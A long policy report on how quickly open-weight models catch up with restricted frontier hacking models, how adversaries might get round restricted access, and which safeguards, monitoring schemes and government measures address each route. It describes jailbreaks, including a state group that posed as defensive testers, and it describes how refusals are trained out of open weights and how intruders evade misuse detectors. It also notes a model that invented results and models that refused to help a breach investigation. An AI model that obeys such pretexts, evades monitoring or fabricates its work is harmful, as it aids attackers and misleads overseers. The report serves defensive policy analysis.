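Researchers usually can't include closed developers' unreleased models in a comparison, so the real lag may exceed four months, according to Tech Jack Solutions' summary of Epoch AI's May analysis. Excluding gated models can also make the lag look shorter. A study that counted only models on general sale would have missed Mythos Preview and measured the lag from Fable 5 in June.

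Developers can also make an open-weight model look better than it is by tuning it to well-known tests. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI checked this ranking with a private test that no developer could have trained on, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, significantly below even Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview scored 80%.

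A test that has become too easy can also make models look closer in ability than they are. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can crash programs using known flaws. That is just ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Epoch AI suspects that the leading models are already close to the highest achievable score. On ExploitBench, a harder test of building exploits for Chrome's V8 engine, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Fable 5 and 76.5% for Sol.

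Open-weight models also tend to fall further behind on long tasks. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. AISI can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. If it loses track, a skilled human operator could take over at that point, and an intelligence service has many of them.

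A well-resourced adversary could also get more out of an open-weight model by adapting its set-up to the model and spending more on computing. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it didn't adapt its own set-up to them. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task the model could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the doubling rate Lyptus measured, that improvement would normally take about ten months. If open-weight models respond in the same way, a group with a large budget could make up for much of the lag by letting them work for longer.

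Most of these tests are also a poor measure of how well models find new flaws. In June, Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark of that skill still hard enough to separate the best models. It cites a claim by the security startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has picked out is easier than searching a whole program for it. Still, open-weight models may be closer to restricted ones at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity.

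### When did an open-weight model reach the level of Mythos Preview?

Approved defenders got Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, they would match it between early August and early November. AISI warned in July that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would match a jump this large. Three models came close to Mythos Preview's level or reached it, depending on the test.

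Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete The Last Ones, in July, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model of any kind to do so. Kimi K3 succeeded in only one run out of ten, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. An attacker can try again, and if each run has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success. But each failed attempt on a real network may alert its defenders. Kimi K3 also never achieved the most serious result on ExploitBench, running code of the attacker's choice, which the leading models achieved on about half of the 41 flaws.

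GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai measured its score on ExploitBench at 54.4%, close to the 57.2% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The comparison is reasonable because the two organizations' separate tests of GLM-5.2 gave scores only three points apart. However, GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by 6 to 7 months on Epoch AI's broader index. Counting back from its release, that would put it level with closed models from before Mythos Preview.

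The best evidence comes from tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October and published as open weights in November. AISI compared it with Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Martin (2026) reports the results in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a small corporate network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder version of the same network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model completed the hardest range. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42.

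Mythos 5 is modestly stronger than Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model had very probably matched Mythos Preview in network attacks by November, about seven months after Glasswing's partners got it. The ranges had no human defenders, and AISI cautions that they don't necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network. They also don't test searching real software for unknown flaws, which is what Glasswing's partners mostly used Mythos for. There is much less evidence that open-weight models have caught up at that task.

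Moonshot caught up sooner than the earlier trend suggested. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and open-weight models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind the trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. Z.ai's leadership also underestimated the pace. In June it expected Chinese models of the Mythos class within six to nine months, or December at the earliest, according to LatestLY's *Beijing-Based Z.ai Launches GLM 5.2 Open-Weight Model*.

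Only the first Glasswing partners had a seven-month head start. An organisation that joined in June had about five months before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public, and one admitted under the wider rules of 6 October had less than two. However, these later members got newer models, which open-weight developers had not yet matched.

The closed models have also kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards against hacking turned off, these two OpenAI models completed the hardest range in every finished run. Unlike The Last Ones, that range has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight equivalent between March and June 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

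### Why safeguards don't survive publication

The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could be misused. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

CAISI got more mixed results when it tested GLM-5.2. The model refused most of the 30 requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit without any stated bad intent. Z.ai had evidently trained it to refuse requests that sound criminal, which doesn't stop an attacker who describes the work neutrally. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks.

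Better training would not solve the problem, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, as a thief could with a stolen copy. The developer also can't monitor or cut off users who run the model themselves, or repair the safeguards in their copies. Z.ai could publish a safer version of GLM-5.2, but nobody would have to switch to it. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those models are closed, so their developers can fix the weaknesses for every user at once.

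Z.ai instead announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting flaws. It gave selected security partners access in the meantime. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, so the partners had a head start of 11 days.

Another option is to publish a model that is worse at hacking. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Since this version still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, either the reduction was small or it affected skills that the ranges don't measure.

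A capable adversary might also restore capabilities that a developer removes from a model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and more than doubled the ExploitBench score through later training alone. A state with its own AI engineers could try something similar on any open-weight model that is good at programming. A criminal group would find this harder, but only one person would need to do the work and share the result.

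A well-resourced adversary is unlikely to have trouble running GLM-5.3. It has 753 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a single server with eight H200 chips. Publishing a model's weights also helps defenders. When OpenAI's models were involved in a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, American models refused requests to help with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2.

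### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Chinese developers now publish the strongest open-weight models, and US export controls limit the advanced chips they can buy. A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models or run fewer experiments, so tighter controls should lengthen the lag behind restricted models. Nobody has measured by how much, because we can't observe what the same companies would have done without controls. The controls were already in force when AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months.

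Followers can also come close to leaders with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about eleven times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower on Epoch AI's general index. Followers benefit from published research, better training methods and, to a disputed extent, distillation. Chip controls probably matter more for a developer that wants to take the lead than for one that wants to stay half a year behind. The controls also take effect slowly, because companies can keep using the chips they already own.

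The lag would grow faster if the best open-weight developers stopped publishing weights. Some developers have already withheld the weights of strong models. Meta, whose LLaMA did much to start the open-weight movement, released Muse Spark only through an API in April 2026, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. But the lag depends on the best model that anyone publishes, so a single company can keep it short. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, attackers would probably have had to rely on GLM-5.3 until another developer published something better.

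A US law can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model's weights, though Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. The Chinese government could block publication, which would keep the model from criminals and other states but not from China's own intelligence services, which could ask the developer for it. Those services may already be able to get a matching model sooner than the public does, since Moonshot had a working model before it published the weights.

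The measured lag can also shrink without any progress by open-weight developers. If American companies hold back new models for longer, as OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes done for safety reasons, the release dates of closed and open-weight models move closer together. The comparison leaves out any much stronger models that these companies' staff and a few selected partners may be using.

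## Which safeguards address which route?

Controls on a restricted model can't stop an adversary from using an open-weight model. An adversary that doesn't want to wait half a year for a comparable one has to get something from the developer, an approved organisation or a person who works for one of them, and safeguards can make that harder. Some limit who has access or what they can do with it, while others detect misuse or reduce the damage afterwards. Safeguards can also conflict, because a developer that monitors its users closely has to see many of their secrets.

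### Who is responsible for each control

Hurel and colleagues match the risks in their taxonomy with technical controls, working procedures and contract terms, and name the party responsible for each. They wrote the list for outside evaluators, but much of it would also suit a bank with an account on a restricted model. The table gives examples for five of the risks.

| Risk | Technical controls (developer) | Procedures | Contract terms (shared) |
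|---|---|---|---|
| Credential compromise | Second proof at login, hardware keys, no more access than the task needs | Training, watching for unusual activity (shared) | Duty to report a breach; security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular reviews, checklists for when people leave (shared) | End date; search for dormant accounts |
| Model theft | Protected environments that don't allow exports | Session logs, screening of staff (shared) | Duty to destroy data |
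| Capability reconstruction | Interfaces limited to the agreed task | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns (developer) | Ban on recording answers for distillation |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or purpose | Vetting, coordinated disclosure (shared) | Duty to report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours |

The developer is responsible for all the technical controls, and no control in the list is the evaluator's responsibility alone. This division is poorly suited to preventing credential theft, because a developer can require hardware keys but can't keep malicious software off another company's laptops. When duties are shared, each side may assume the other has closed an old account, so a contract should name who does each task.

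The list also barely covers flaws found in other software, because evaluators mainly study the model itself. The closest control is a policy on how evaluators store, send and retain transcripts of the model's answers. Transcripts held by a member of Project Glasswing could be the most valuable thing a thief would find there.

### Limiting who holds access

Entry checks decide which organisations get access, but someone also has to control which people and programs use it. If each person has a named account instead of a shared login, a log entry points to an individual, and the developer can close one account without cutting off a whole hospital.

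Expiry dates limit how long someone can use access they shouldn't have. An API key stolen at a random moment will work for another three and a half days on average if keys change weekly, and for six months if they change yearly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites similar practices in other industries, where auditors get temporary accounts that switch off automatically. It also describes separation of duties, under which no one can complete a sensitive task alone.

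For the most dangerous models, a developer could restrict use to secured terminals in controlled buildings. A stolen password would then be useless to anyone who couldn't get into one of those buildings. But few companies could use a model for routine coding if their engineers had to travel to such a building each time.

An independent body could also take over the vetting by accrediting security professionals, so that developers would not have to judge applications from competitors themselves. But one false accreditation might give an adversary access to several developers' programmes.

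Separation of duties can make it harder for a recruited insider to copy a protected file, but none of these safeguards stops that person from describing a flaw to someone else.

### Limiting what access allows

A developer can limit a model's general functions, for example by capping the number of requests or the computing time per answer. It can also limit functions that matter mainly for hacking, such as access to a command line or security tools. General limits are easier to apply, but they make the model worse at everything.

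A usage cap works best against distillation. At 200 requests a day, an intruder with one account would need more than two years to collect the 150,000 exchanges that DeepSeek allegedly had with Claude. But a cap low enough to stop an intruder who wants to find only one serious flaw would also make the model useless to defenders.

Another option is a narrow model that can do security work but little else. The developer could train a small model on a large model's answers about security, or try to remove unwanted abilities from the large one. The developer could also add filters or train the model to refuse other requests, though users may be able to jailbreak these protections. Researchers have yet to establish whether a model can lose its other abilities and remain good at security work. Someone who stole a narrow model couldn't misuse the original's knowledge of biology, for example, but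 would still get the hacking skills that make a restricted security model worth stealing.

Ordinary customers never need a model's weights, so developers can withhold them. Evaluators sometimes need to examine a model's internals, and Charnock and colleagues recommend letting them do this with analysis tools provided through an API, without giving them the weights. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may still be able to work out details of its size and structure.

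### Detecting misuse

Developers can collect three kinds of records. *Usage data* covers how many requests an account sends, when it sends them and which functions it uses. *Login data* covers failed attempts, the keys in use and the length of each session. *Content* includes the requests, the answers and sometimes the model's reasoning. Usage and login data can expose a clumsy thief without revealing a customer's code, but they may miss a patient one.

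False alarms are a serious problem because nearly all users are honest. Suppose that 5,000 people use a model and an intruder controls one of their accounts. Suppose also that a detector flags the stolen account on 90% of days and each honest account on 1% of days. The detector would raise about 50 false alarms a day, and fewer than 2% of all alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 15%, but someone would still have to investigate about six alarms a day, probably by reading what the users had asked.

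Someone also has to examine the records in time to respond. Google had evidence of Linwei Ding's uploads for 19 months without acting on it. Regularly having a person review a sample of accounts, without waiting for an alarm, would give a developer some chance of catching an insider whose behaviour never looks unusual.

### Why partners don't want to be watched

An approved organisation may send the model the source code of its payment system and get back a list of ways to break into it. Records of these exchanges may also contain customers' personal details or a client's secrets. The organisation may have a legal duty to protect this information, and it may not trust the developer with it. Google, for example, is a launch partner of Project Glasswing but also competes with Anthropic.

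Security is another reason for reluctance. A developer that keeps the requests of 200 organisations also holds a record of many of their unrepaired flaws. An adversary that broke into the developer, or recruited someone on its monitoring team, might get the whole record at once. Retaining data therefore makes stolen credentials less dangerous to the public, but it also makes the developer a better target for anyone looking for such flaws.

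Developers could limit this risk by keeping usage and login data for all users but content only for those with more dangerous permissions. Anthropic and OpenAI already link access to data retention, but competition discourages such requirements because a developer that demands less monitoring may win customers from its rivals.

An organisation could instead keep the full records itself and show them to the developer only after an alarm. This would protect its secrets better, but an intruder or insider with enough control over its systems might delete the records before the developer sees them.

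### Secure enclaves and encrypted analysis

A secure enclave is a protected area inside a processor that encrypts its data and isolates it from the rest of the computer. A bank could send encrypted code to an enclave running both the model and a program that looks for misuse. The bank would receive the answer, and the developer would receive nothing except an alarm if the program found something suspicious. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves for protecting the developer, by letting evaluators work with a model without taking its weights. In principle, one enclave could protect both the bank's code and the developer's weights.

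Enclaves are only a partial solution for now. A frontier model may need several servers, so the protection would have to cover every server and the connections between them. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools in general probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large computations. Even with a perfect enclave, the developer would still face the false alarms described above, with less information to sort them out. At some point, the developer would have to ask the bank to reveal the request.

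Homomorphic encryption goes further by allowing calculations on data that stay encrypted. Simple masking illustrates the idea. A company wants someone else to add 40 and 60 without learning either number, so it adds a secret 1,000 to the first and a secret 2,000 to the second. The other party adds 1,040 and 2,060 and returns 3,100. The company subtracts 3,000 and gets 100. Real schemes use much stronger mathematics and can handle more complicated calculations.

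A developer could use such a method to study patterns in a customer's sensitive data without reading them. But normally only the customer can decrypt the result, so the developer would have to trust the customer to report it honestly. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could reduce that need for trust. Running a whole frontier model on encrypted data would currently be far too slow. Simple counts are more practical, but a developer can usually count its customers' requests already.

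Neither technology can identify the person making a request. If an intruder uses an approved account, an enclave protects the intruder's requests from the developer's staff just as well as it protects the owner's.

### Running the model as a testing service

A developer or government operating a very dangerous model could give outsiders no direct access to it. With a client's permission, its staff would use the model to attack the client's systems as a hostile state might, then tell the client what to repair. They could also search widely used software for flaws and report them to the makers. Anthropic's scanning service is less restrictive, because customers start the scans themselves and receive the results automatically.

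This would greatly reduce the number of credentials to protect, perhaps from thousands to a few dozen. An adversary could no longer get the model by hacking a bank or bribing one of its analysts.

However, the operator would need access to many clients' sensitive systems, which would make the operator itself an excellent target. Imitating a sophisticated attacker can also take skilled people weeks or months. If each test took a team two weeks, testing 200 organisations a year would require eight teams. A capable model might speed this up, but the operator would still have to understand each client's systems and avoid disrupting them.

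The organisations that most need help may also be unable to pay. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and a small hospital would also have to pay for the testers' time. A developer may see little reason to set up such a service unless it can charge enough. If an intelligence agency ran the service, clients might fear that it would keep some flaws secret to use in its own attacks, or that regulators would hold them liable for flaws the agency found.

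The operator might also have to withhold details to keep its methods secret, which would make repairs harder. The client would still receive a list of its own weaknesses, so the service would do little to stop an insider or intruder there from stealing it.

### Limiting the damage

A developer should be able to cancel a stolen credential within minutes of learning about the theft, but the time before discovery usually matters more. If an intruder has already used an account for 81 days, it makes little difference whether the developer takes a minute or an hour to close it.

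Hurel and colleagues recommend a duty to report breaches to the other party to the contract, but other members also need a warning, because the thief may have entered through a supplier that many members use. A prompt notice would let these other members replace their keys and check their logs. The developer may hesitate to send one before it knows what happened, because a false alarm could interrupt security work at hundreds of organisations.

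Cancelling a key doesn't recover stolen findings, so the organisation also has to repair the flaws or protect the systems that contain them. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that hospitals and utilities often can't install a fix immediately because their systems have to run all day. They want the government to help these operators choose other protective measures and decide which flaws are urgent. For instance, a utility might disconnect a vulnerable machine from the internet until it can schedule the repair.

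### The US order and the unpublished framework

Governments can help with things that developers can't do alone, such as recognising a front company from classified intelligence. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, asked agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

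The order requires "appropriate" confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk measures when the government gets a model. These address a weakness, since government testers may use a model before anyone else outside the company. But they apply only to the government's own access. The order sets no security requirements for the trusted partners, although they have far more people and computers to protect.

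The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) found that it was still unpublished in mid-October.

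According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, requires high-security storage and calls for detailed logs of who uses the model. These measures would help against insiders and thieves, but outsiders can't check how strict they are. Axios also reported that it was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner and whether foreign governments could. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes similar uncertainty among companies that want to join.

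Sources disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The article points to the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Two weeks after those controls, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. CNBC's reporting, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people who said the administration had begun deciding which companies got the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

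Government selection could keep out applicants that a developer would wrongly accept. It could also favour political allies, and the secrecy makes that hard to detect. The review may shorten defenders' head start by up to a month if competitors keep improving their models in the meantime.

The framework exempts open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* argues that the exemption will become harder to defend as open models approach the hacking abilities of closed ones. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so ending the exemption from a voluntary American review would probably change little.

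The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, check them and distribute repairs. The White House launched it in July. If it speeds up repairs, stolen findings will be useful for less time. But a central record of confirmed, unrepaired flaws would be very attractive to a foreign intelligence service, so the clearinghouse needs at least as much protection as the companies that report to it.

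A later agreement does less to protect restricted access. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised internal controls and independent audits. The published principles mainly concern what the models might do rather than the risk that someone steals them, and the government announced no means of enforcement.

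### Sharing warnings between developers

An adversary that one developer has banned can try another developer's models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit, runs a system for sharing warnings among its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Meserole (2026), the forum's director, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that all six had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models.

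Sharing information between developers should help most against distillation and resold accounts. If Anthropic identifies a reseller that controls thousands of accounts, OpenAI could look for the same payment details or the same pattern of requests. Sharing could also help against false applications, because an applicant rejected by one developer may get access from another.

Meserole asks the government for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they volunteer to agencies might become public. Without that guidance, a company's lawyers may advise against sharing. The arrangement also covers only the six developers. An approved bank, a small evaluator or an outside contractor may notice an intruder first, but would need another way to pass on the warning.

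### Routes and safeguards compared

In the table, "in use" means that at least one company or government has announced the safeguard or put it into practice. It doesn't mean that every restricted programme has the safeguard or that it works well. Controls on access don't cover the last two routes.

| Route | In use | Proposed or not yet shown to be in use | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
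| False application or front company | Checks on identity, ownership and past work; fewer permissions for users who pass only light checks | Independent accreditation; wider use of government intelligence | A plausible company that no government has identified |
| Legal pressure on an honest member | Ownership rules; separate approval for each organisation; scanning products that don't supply exploits | A testing service that shares limited results | Flaws that the member knows about and must report |
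| Stolen credential at a member or contractor | Hardware keys, weekly API keys, user limits, monitoring, account closure | Prompt warnings to other members; common security standards; misuse detection inside enclaves | A patient intruder on an approved user's own computer |
| Insider | Background checks, limits on user numbers, logs | Separation of duties; the US framework's insider-risk terms, which remain unpublished | Anything a person can remember or photograph |
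| Theft of the weights | Access through an API; two-person approval; limits on outgoing data | Enclaves that cover a whole frontier model; more government help with security | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |
| Distillation | Account bans, hidden reasoning, warnings through the Frontier Model Forum | Marks in the model's answers that help trace copies; clearer rules on sharing information | Many small accounts on the public version of the model |
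| Stolen findings | Private reporting, faster disclosure deadlines from January 2027, the US clearinghouse | Strict rules for storing and deleting transcripts; more help for operators that can't install fixes quickly | Flaws that stay unrepaired for months |
| Studying public repairs | No control on access; frequent updates shorten the exposure | Other protective measures until users can install the update | Attacks on anyone who updates late |
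| Open-weight or self-built models | No control on access; US chip controls may slow some developers | None in the US review framework, which exempts open models | Any matching model that someone publishes or a state builds |

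## What is restricted access worth if a determined state can get round it?

Restricting a model can't be relied on to keep a determined state out for good, because no set of safeguards closes every route. Supporters argue that restriction still keeps out most attackers, makes access slower and more expensive for the few who can get round it, and gives defenders time to repair their systems. Critics reply that it leaves most defenders without the best tools, while attackers get similar ones within months anyway.

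### The arguments for and against

Weaker attackers matter because there are many of them. A lone criminal who can't fool a vetting team or bribe an analyst has to wait for an open-weight model, even if a foreign intelligence service gained access on the first day. The service has little reason to share its access, though it could lose control of what it has taken, as the NSA lost control of its EternalBlue exploit.

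A campaign against an approved organisation ties up an intelligence service's specialists and may expose the service's methods. Critics doubt that this burden matters much, because a state can do a lot with a model that anyone may use. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its public coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the group told the model it was doing defensive testing and had it do 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the model invented some results, so the operators had to check its work. Both sides can cite this case. The group got real help without a restricted model, but Anthropic caught it because the model ran on computers that Anthropic could monitor.

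The argument that restricted access gives defenders time to prepare has the widest support. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that every organisation that uses business software strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned of a "limited window" for doing so, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

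Many of the organisations that most need to prepare can't use the restricted models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, five days after that warning. A small water company with old equipment and one IT technician would struggle to qualify, and might not be able to act on the results if it did. Supporters of restricted access answer that a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, including people who have never used the model. That is true of Linux or Firefox, but such repairs don't help with a control system that only the water company runs, or one that its supplier no longer updates.

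Critics also point out that a developer can restrict only its own model. In an article for Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that the United States can't use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a parallel with the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption. The knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had largely given up by 2000. However, those controls were meant to last indefinitely. A developer that restricts a model for six months only needs rivals to take that long to catch up, and open-weight models have taken roughly that long.

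A list of members can become a list of targets, because a hospital that joins a programme may attract attackers who would otherwise have ignored it. This is a serious risk for members, but it is a poor argument for general release, which would give the same attackers the model without their having to hack anyone. It is a better argument for strict security requirements and for not publishing members' names.

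### How long a head start lasts

A simple model shows how the risk of circumvention shortens a head start. Suppose that an open-weight model will match the restricted one after *L* months. Until then, a particular adversary gets round the restriction at a constant rate of *h* per month. The defenders' head start over that adversary ends when either of these things happens, and its expected length in months is:

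(1 − e<sup>−*hL*</sup>) / *h*

The term e<sup>−*hL*</sup> is the chance that the adversary is still shut out when the open-weight model arrives. The formula comes from adding up the chance that the adversary is still shut out at each moment before then. For example, a month in which that chance is 80% adds 0.8 months to the expected head start.

If *L* is 6 and *h* is 0.05, the adversary has about a 5% chance of getting in during any one month and a 26% chance over six months. The expected head start is 5.2 months. If *h* is 0.2, the chance over six months rises to 70% and the expected head start falls to 3.5 months. The table gives the expected head start for other values.

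| Circumvention rate per month (*h*) | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

However long the lag is, the expected head start can't exceed 1/*h*, which is five months when *h* is 0.2. Measures that slow rivals down, such as chip controls, are therefore worth much less if adversaries can easily get access to the restricted model. If *h* is 0.2 and the lag is six months, either halving *h* or doubling the lag would add about one month to the expected head start.

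Each adversary has its own rate. If a state's rate is 0.2 and a petty criminal's is close to zero, defenders can expect 3.5 months of protection against the state and nearly six against the criminal. A restriction keeps some of its value after a state gets round it, unless the state passes on what it obtained.

These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. A constant rate is also unrealistic, because a campaign that takes months to prepare is unlikely to succeed in the first week, and a growing programme gives attackers more ways in. Defenders also can't tell when their head start has ended. At a rate of 0.2 a month, the adversary has an 18% chance of getting in during the first month, so an organisation that schedules its most urgent repair for month five is taking a considerable risk.

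The delay helps only if defenders fix flaws before it ends. Suppose they know about all the flaws on the first day and fix half of those remaining either every two months or every two years. The next table shows the average share they will have fixed when the adversary gets the capability six months later.

| Circumvention rate per month (*h*) | Half fixed every two months | Half fixed every two years |
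|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 79% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 9% |

Better security for the model helps more when repairs are fast. Cutting the rate from 0.2 to 0.05 then raises the share of flaws fixed from 61% to 79%, compared with a rise from 9% to 14% when repairs are slow. The open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported look more like the slow case, as only about 12% had a known fix by November. For that software, spending on maintainers would probably protect more people than spending on guarding the model.

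### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5, without a licence. This was a far larger group than any developer had chosen to exclude.

The White House was already unhappy with Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House says it threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Mythos was available to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the entity was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without any such threat.

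Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. It had told the government about Fable 5 several times beforehand and heard no objection, according to a source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic, warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that users could jailbreak the models. At least five other companies contacted officials.

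The next day, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A company source said that Anthropic was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, but was given no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter imposing the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

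The law firm Mayer Brown describes the government's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026): a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule that applies when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both were new uses of the law. The department had long held that using software remotely was not an export, but in the letter it treated sending requests through an API as one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

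Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Amazon's researchers had found several flaws this way and, in one case, obtained code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every other model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. An administration source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

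### The experts' letter and the return of the models

On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. More than 100 security experts and executives signed it, including people from Adobe, Zoom and Nvidia. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the signatories wrote that the jailbreak only allowed secure code review, which they did not regard as an offensive ability, and that other models could do the same. They called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

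The letter makes a stronger case for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Stamos himself told Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). An official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems during tests (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The government had good reason to worry about who could use Mythos, even if Amazon's findings about Fable were minor.

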